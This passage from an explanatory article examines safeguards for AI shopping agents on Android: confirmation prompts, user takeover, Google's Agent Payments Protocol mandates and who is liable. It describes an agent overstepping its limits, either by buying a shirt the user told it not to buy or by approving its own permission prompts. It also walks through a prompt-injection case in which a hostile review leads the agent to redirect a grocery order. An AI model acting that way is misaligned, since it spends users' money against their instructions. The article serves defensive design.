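These routes could also be safer than operating an app's screen. If the grocery shop offered agents a function for filling a cart but none for changing an address, an agent misled by a hostile review couldn't redirect the order through that route. The shopper would get something close to a limited account for her agent, without having to manage a second login. This would protect her only if the agent couldn't fall back on the ordinary screen, where it could still change the address.

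The framework also favors preinstalled assistants, because only they can use it. Google describes Android as an open platform for other companies' agents, and the European settlement mentioned earlier requires it to give rivals comparable access. More companies will then have a powerful permission, so Google will need to vet them.

Letting independent assistants use a framework like Google's could still improve security overall. An assistant that now relies on accessibility access may be able to read every app the user opens. With such a framework, an assistant ordering groceries could request access to the grocery app alone, and Android could keep it out of the rest.

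## Asking the user before a login, a payment or a change

An agent confined to the grocery app can still send the order to the wrong address, because the delivery address is in that app. The shopper then has to catch the mistake herself. Designers have given her four ways to do this. She can watch the agent work. The agent can pause for a confirmation, so that she can approve or refuse a stated action, or for a takeover, so that she can do the step herself. She can also give permission in advance, within limits such as a maximum price, and let the agent finish without her.

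### When Gemini stops and asks

Google's rules for its phone agent, as published in June 2026, use takeover for some sensitive steps and confirmation for others.

| Step in the grocery order | What Google's rules provide |
|---|---|
| Signing in or creating an account | Gemini may ask the user to take control |
| Entering a password or card details | Gemini may ask the user to take control |
| Placing the order | Gemini may ask the user to take control |
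| Changing the delivery address | Gemini aims to ask for confirmation |
| Sending the courier a message | Gemini aims to ask for confirmation |
| Adding milk to the cart | No pause listed |

This division makes sense. A takeover keeps passwords and card numbers out of the chat and shows the shopper the shop's own checkout page. If hostile text has misled the agent, the agent's summary of the order may be wrong, but the shop's page should still show where the groceries are going. A confirmation is quicker because the shopper only has to answer a question, but she depends more on whoever wrote it.

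Google says only that Gemini "may" pause and "aims to" ask, and doesn't explain what triggers a pause. If the model decides whether a tap counts as a purchase, text on the screen could influence that decision.

Later accounts suggest the practice hasn't changed much. In a post on Android's safeguards, Google says Gemini is designed to require confirmation before it buys anything. In Singh's test in late November, Gemini still stopped at the checkout page, though nothing on the screen blocked it from going further.

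Newsroom America's *Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) reports that Google designed Tasks, its broader agent, to ask for confirmation before critical steps such as clicking "Buy", after which it can pay through Google Pay. The phone agent instead leaves the payment to the user. Tasks sometimes leaves the final click to the user too, according to Rijo's *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (2026).

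### Watching the agent work

Google calls monitoring Gemini while it operates an app "the most important way to protect against risk". If the user leaves the live view, a notification she can't dismiss stays at the top of the screen.

This advice is hard to reconcile with the reason people use an agent. At the speed of the open-source phone agents that Qian and colleagues tested, a twenty-step order would need one and a half to five minutes of continuous attention. The shopper could probably have placed a repeat order herself in that time. Google's virtual display is meant to let her do something else while the agent works.

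Singh did watch, mostly because seeing a phone operate itself was novel. Most people probably won't still be watching by their tenth grocery order.

Watching the agent work can't reveal text too faint for people to see, and a redirected tap may complete a purchase before the user notices the wrong app. She is more likely to catch slow, visible mistakes, such as six cartons of milk in the cart, which are also the easiest to reverse at checkout. Watching is a useful extra, but it looks like a poor choice for the main protection.

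### What a confirmation has to do

A confirmation protects the user only if it appears every time, so ordinary code should trigger it rather than the model. This is easier in a browser, which can detect when a page is submitting a form. Software that operates a native app from screenshots may have only the location of the model's next tap, and may need the app's own description of the button to determine what the tap will do. The shop and the payment company always know when they have received an order, so they may be the most dependable place for the check.

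The confirmation also has to appear where neither the page nor the agent can alter or answer it, because prompts can be clickjacked and agents can press "Allow" by themselves. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of open rules for purchases by AI agents. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles in a purchase, including the shop, the payment processor and the agent. The only role that must never depend on a language model is the screen where the user gives consent. Every check in the protocol must run in deterministic code, which applies the same rule in the same way each time.

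The content of the prompt matters just as much. Suppose the shopper has asked for delivery to her new home at 12 Mill Lane, but a hostile review has led the agent to enter 41 Dock Street. Before the agent places the order, she sees one of these two prompts.

| | Vague prompt | Specific prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Finish your grocery order? | Place this order? |
| Shop | Not shown | The shop's verified name |
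| Delivery | Your new address | 41 Dock Street. You asked for 12 Mill Lane |
| Payment | $64.20 from your saved card | $64.20 from the card ending 4417 |
| What approval covers | Whatever is in the checkout when the agent taps | This order only, with no changes |

She would very likely approve the vague prompt, because the total is about what she expected and she did ask for a new address. A warning that the address is new wouldn't help, because the right address is also new. She needs to see the street, preferably next to the one she asked for.

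To show the user both the address she requested and the one the agent entered, the software must keep her original request somewhere the agent can't change it. If the software takes the requested address from the agent's notes, hostile text may already have changed that too. Ordinary code can compare the two addresses, at least when she typed hers in full. If she wrote "my new place", the software would have to look it up in her contacts or ask her.

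Finally, the approval has to apply to exactly the order she saw. Otherwise the agent could show her Mill Lane, get her approval and then submit Dock Street. AP2 prevents this with a hash, a short code that is computed from data and changes if the data changes. The shop signs a record of the checkout, and her approval includes that record's hash. Before completing the order, the shop has to confirm that the hash matches its latest version of the checkout. If the order has changed since she approved it, the hashes differ and the shop must refuse it.

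This protects the delivery address only if the shop's signed record includes it. AP2 leaves the contents of that record to the shopping system. The sample record in its documentation lists the shop, items, price and shipping policy, but no address. A shop that adopted the protocol would do well to include it.

With a takeover, the shopper presses the button on the page she is reading, so nothing has to relay her approval. This helps with apps that don't support signed orders. But the shop decides what the checkout page shows, and if the address is in small print below a picture of strawberries, the takeover may not work much better than the vague prompt.

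### How carefully people approve

A prompt fails if people don't read it, and research on older warnings suggests many may not. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, studied the permission lists that Android then showed before installing an app. They surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In each group, only 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. In the survey, 3% correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed.

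People respond less to a prompt the more often they see it, an effect psychologists call habituation. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues showed people permission warnings as they installed apps on their phones over three weeks. Participants heeded the warnings substantially less as the weeks passed, but the decline was much smaller for those whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

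But people don't ignore every warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined records of more than 25 million browser warnings. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate, which often appeared on harmless sites. Whether people heed a warning seems to depend a great deal on its design and how often it is right.

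Most data on AI agents comes from programmers. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably reasonable, so the high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean users were careless. If one request in a thousand were harmful, refusing all the harmful requests instead of none would lower the approval rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. To find out how often users refuse harmful requests, researchers would have to count those requests separately.

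Anthropic also found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among highly experienced users. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from approving each step to stepping in when something looked wrong. A programmer can often inspect the code afterward and undo a bad change, but a grocery order is harder to undo once it has left the shop.

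The main studies of phone agents measured what the agents did or what people could see on a screen. They didn't measure what owners approved, which would be the most useful data here, so they don't show how often the owner of a Gemini phone would notice a wrong address at checkout. A researcher could test this fairly easily by giving people a few weeks of ordinary orders to approve, changing the address in a small number of them, and comparing vague approval prompts with specific ones.

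For now, older research suggests asking the user rarely and making important prompts look different from routine ones. A shopper who has approved several requests about cookie notices in a week is less likely to read an important one carefully.

### Permission given in advance

Asking the user once, at the beginning, interrupts them least. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) supports both this and ordinary approval at checkout, using the same signed records for each.

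AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains that payment systems are designed for a person pressing "buy" on a trusted site. When an agent does it, the shop can't tell whether the customer wanted the purchase. AP2 addresses this with mandates, which are signed records of permission that reveal any later tampering. A checkout mandate shows the shop what the agent may buy. A linked payment mandate shows the payment companies who may receive the money, how much and from which card.

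If the shopper is present, the agent fills the cart and the shop returns its signed checkout. The agent drafts a checkout mandate and a payment mandate and passes them to the approval screen. The screen shows them to her, confirms her identity, perhaps with a fingerprint, and signs them. The company that holds her card details verifies the payment mandate and issues a payment token, which stands in for the card number. The agent passes the token and the checkout mandate to the shop. The shop checks the order against the mandate, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout.

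When the agent pays with a token, it never needs the card number, so it can't leak the number to a fake page. The token also adds a check that cards have lacked, since domain matching doesn't cover them. A payment mandate names the business to be paid, and the token must be limited to the checkout the user approved, so a stolen token shouldn't work for an unrelated purchase.

A user could still approve a payment to a fake shop, because the mandate would accurately name the fake shop. She is better protected if she has listed the real shop beforehand.

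In what AP2 calls a "Human Not Present" purchase, the user approves limits in advance. The documentation gives the example of a user who wants a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The agent has to restate her request as it understands it, and she authenticates and then approves the conditions. Her approval creates an open mandate, which contains limits instead of a finished order. When the agent later finds a suitable order, it signs that order with its own cryptographic key, and the shop and the payment companies check the order against her limits.

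The limits can cover:

- the shops that may receive the order and the payment
- the acceptable products and their quantities
- the card or other payment method
- the amount of a single payment
- how often the agent may pay, and the total budget
- the dates on which it may pay

These safeguards all work even if the agent's model is completely misled. AP2 is designed on the assumption that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and that any AI agent could be an attacker, which is consistent with most test results so far.

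If the shopper sets her limits before the agent opens the shop, a hostile review also can't influence them. At checkout, by contrast, she would be approving an order that the agent put together after reading the shop's pages and reviews.

Small payments can add up if a user limits only the size of each one. Suppose she allows a grocery payment of up to $80 every week but sets no end date, maximum number of payments or total budget. The agent could spend $4,160 in a year (80 × 52). A total budget of $320 would stop it after four full payments. AP2 recommends that a mandate last no longer than the task requires, but it doesn't make a budget compulsory.

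A misled agent might also try to use one mandate for several orders. AP2 forbids the agent to submit another order until it receives proof that the previous one was rejected. But AP2 permits, and doesn't require, the payment companies to reject overlapping orders. Since AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker, it would be better for the protocol to require someone other than the agent to make this check.

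None of the listed limits covers the delivery address, which is the most obvious gap for the grocery order. An order for the right groceries, from the right shop, at the right price, would satisfy all of them even if it went to Dock Street. Developers can add new kinds of limits, and an address limit seems like one of the first they should add. A shop can also refuse to go ahead until the user returns and confirms the purchase, and it could do this whenever an order made in her absence goes to a new address.

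One company may play several or all of AP2's roles. The company that supplies the agent can also supply the approval screen, and in one version it signs the mandate with its own key instead of the user's. That signature proves that the company recorded an approval, but it is weaker evidence that the user gave one, because she would have to trust the company's records.

### What Gemini had adopted by November 2026

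In *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, Google announced that it was transferring AP2 to the industry association whose standards also underlie passkeys. On the same day, Google released version 0.2, which added support for purchases without the user present. FIDO's working groups on agent authentication and payments will continue developing the standard. The transfer should make shops and the makers of rival assistants more willing to use AP2, though none of them has to.

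The alliance is also receiving Verifiable Intent, a compatible standard that Google developed with Mastercard for keeping a tamper-proof log of what a user authorized. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* explains that the standard is needed because the customer's intent is less visible at the moment of payment when an agent buys something on its own.

On 17 November, Google announced that purchases in Gemini's Tasks use AP2. According to Newsroom America, it works with American Express, Mastercard and Visa to replace the numbers of supported cards with tokens. The user can set a hard spending cap beforehand. In Google's example, Gemini asked about wattage and color, chose a phone charger, and bought it through Google Pay with a discount code. Google acknowledges that testing hasn't eliminated every mistake.

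Because Gemini is supposed to pause before "Buy", this looks closer to AP2's purchases with the user present than to shopping in her absence. The published accounts don't explain whose key signs the approval, or whether the card networks enforce the spending cap or only Google's software does. A cap that Google's software enforces outside the model would protect the user from a misled agent, and one that the networks enforce would also protect her if Google's software failed.

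After Gemini buys something, the user can check the purchase on a new Google Wallet page called Agents. Rao and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Google Wallet adds Agents for Gemini purchases, starting with US profiles*, found that the page lists Gemini's purchases and requires a US payment profile. Android users could open it only in a web browser, while the iPhone app already included it. The list can't stop a wrong order, but it could help the user notice one in time to cancel.

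AP2 changes little about a purchase inside the grocery shop's own Android app. Gemini still operates the ordinary screen there and leaves the payment to the user, so the shop has no mandate to check. AP2 helps only where the shop and the payment companies take part.

### Fewer interruptions or a last check

For a routine purchase, advance permission may be safer than a prompt the user has stopped reading. If a shopper orders the same groceries every week, limits on the shop, the products, the amount and, ideally, the address would catch most serious errors without prompting her. She could lose at most $80 on a single $80 payment.

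A spending cap doesn't prevent damage that involves no payment, such as a changed recovery email or a medical form sent to a stranger. The user still needs to specifically confirm each action of this kind. She also needs to confirm the first order to a new address, because she has no earlier order to compare it with.

How many prompts a user should tolerate also depends on who is responsible when something goes wrong. Google's terms make the user responsible for what its phone agent does, so Google doesn't accept responsibility if the agent fails to pause when it should. This gives Google less reason to add pauses that might annoy people, although bad publicity and the risk of losing customers presumably give it some reason to add them.

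Google Pay's agentic checkout buys products for the user at certain US shops. The purchase fails if the price rises above the total she confirmed, but if the agent buys the wrong item, Google tells her on its help page to contact the shop. In an earlier version of that page, Google described the shop as solely responsible for setting the price and fulfilling the order.

The rules are similar when someone buys a product directly from a Gemini chat. Google's *Get help with your shopping in Gemini Apps* tells her to review the order after Google Pay has filled in the delivery address and payment method. Because the address comes from her Google account, it would be harder to change through text on the shop's page. But if she has moved and hasn't updated the account, the order may go to her old flat. For cancellations, returns and problems with an item, Google again sends her to the shop.

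The shop may reasonably respond that it delivered the order it received, and it would probably lose money by refunding groceries that someone has already eaten. Newsroom America reports that purchases through Gemini keep the card's usual purchase protections, so the user may do better to ask the card company for a refund. Consumer law may also give the user rights that Google's help pages don't mention. But it is harder to claim that a purchase was unauthorized when it came from the user's own account, through an agent the user had switched on.

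Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one. The agent's provider records the instruction, the shop records the order and the payment service records the charge. All three records can be accurate without showing that the purchase broke the user's instruction.

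The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also direct the government's standards institute to identify or develop ways to verify that a user had delegated authority to an agent. But as Fortune points out, the bill wouldn't expressly require records connecting the user's instruction to the final outcome across all the companies involved.

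AP2's mandates can provide much of that connection, since the shop and the payment companies hold matching records of the shopper's limits and the order. If a shop accepted an order outside those limits, the records would show that it should have refused, which would strengthen the shopper's case for a refund. But AP2 leaves disputes for others to handle, so the records alone don't determine who pays.

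They could also count against her. If the agent sent the right groceries to Dock Street and her mandate didn't limit the address, the shop could show that the order met every condition she signed.
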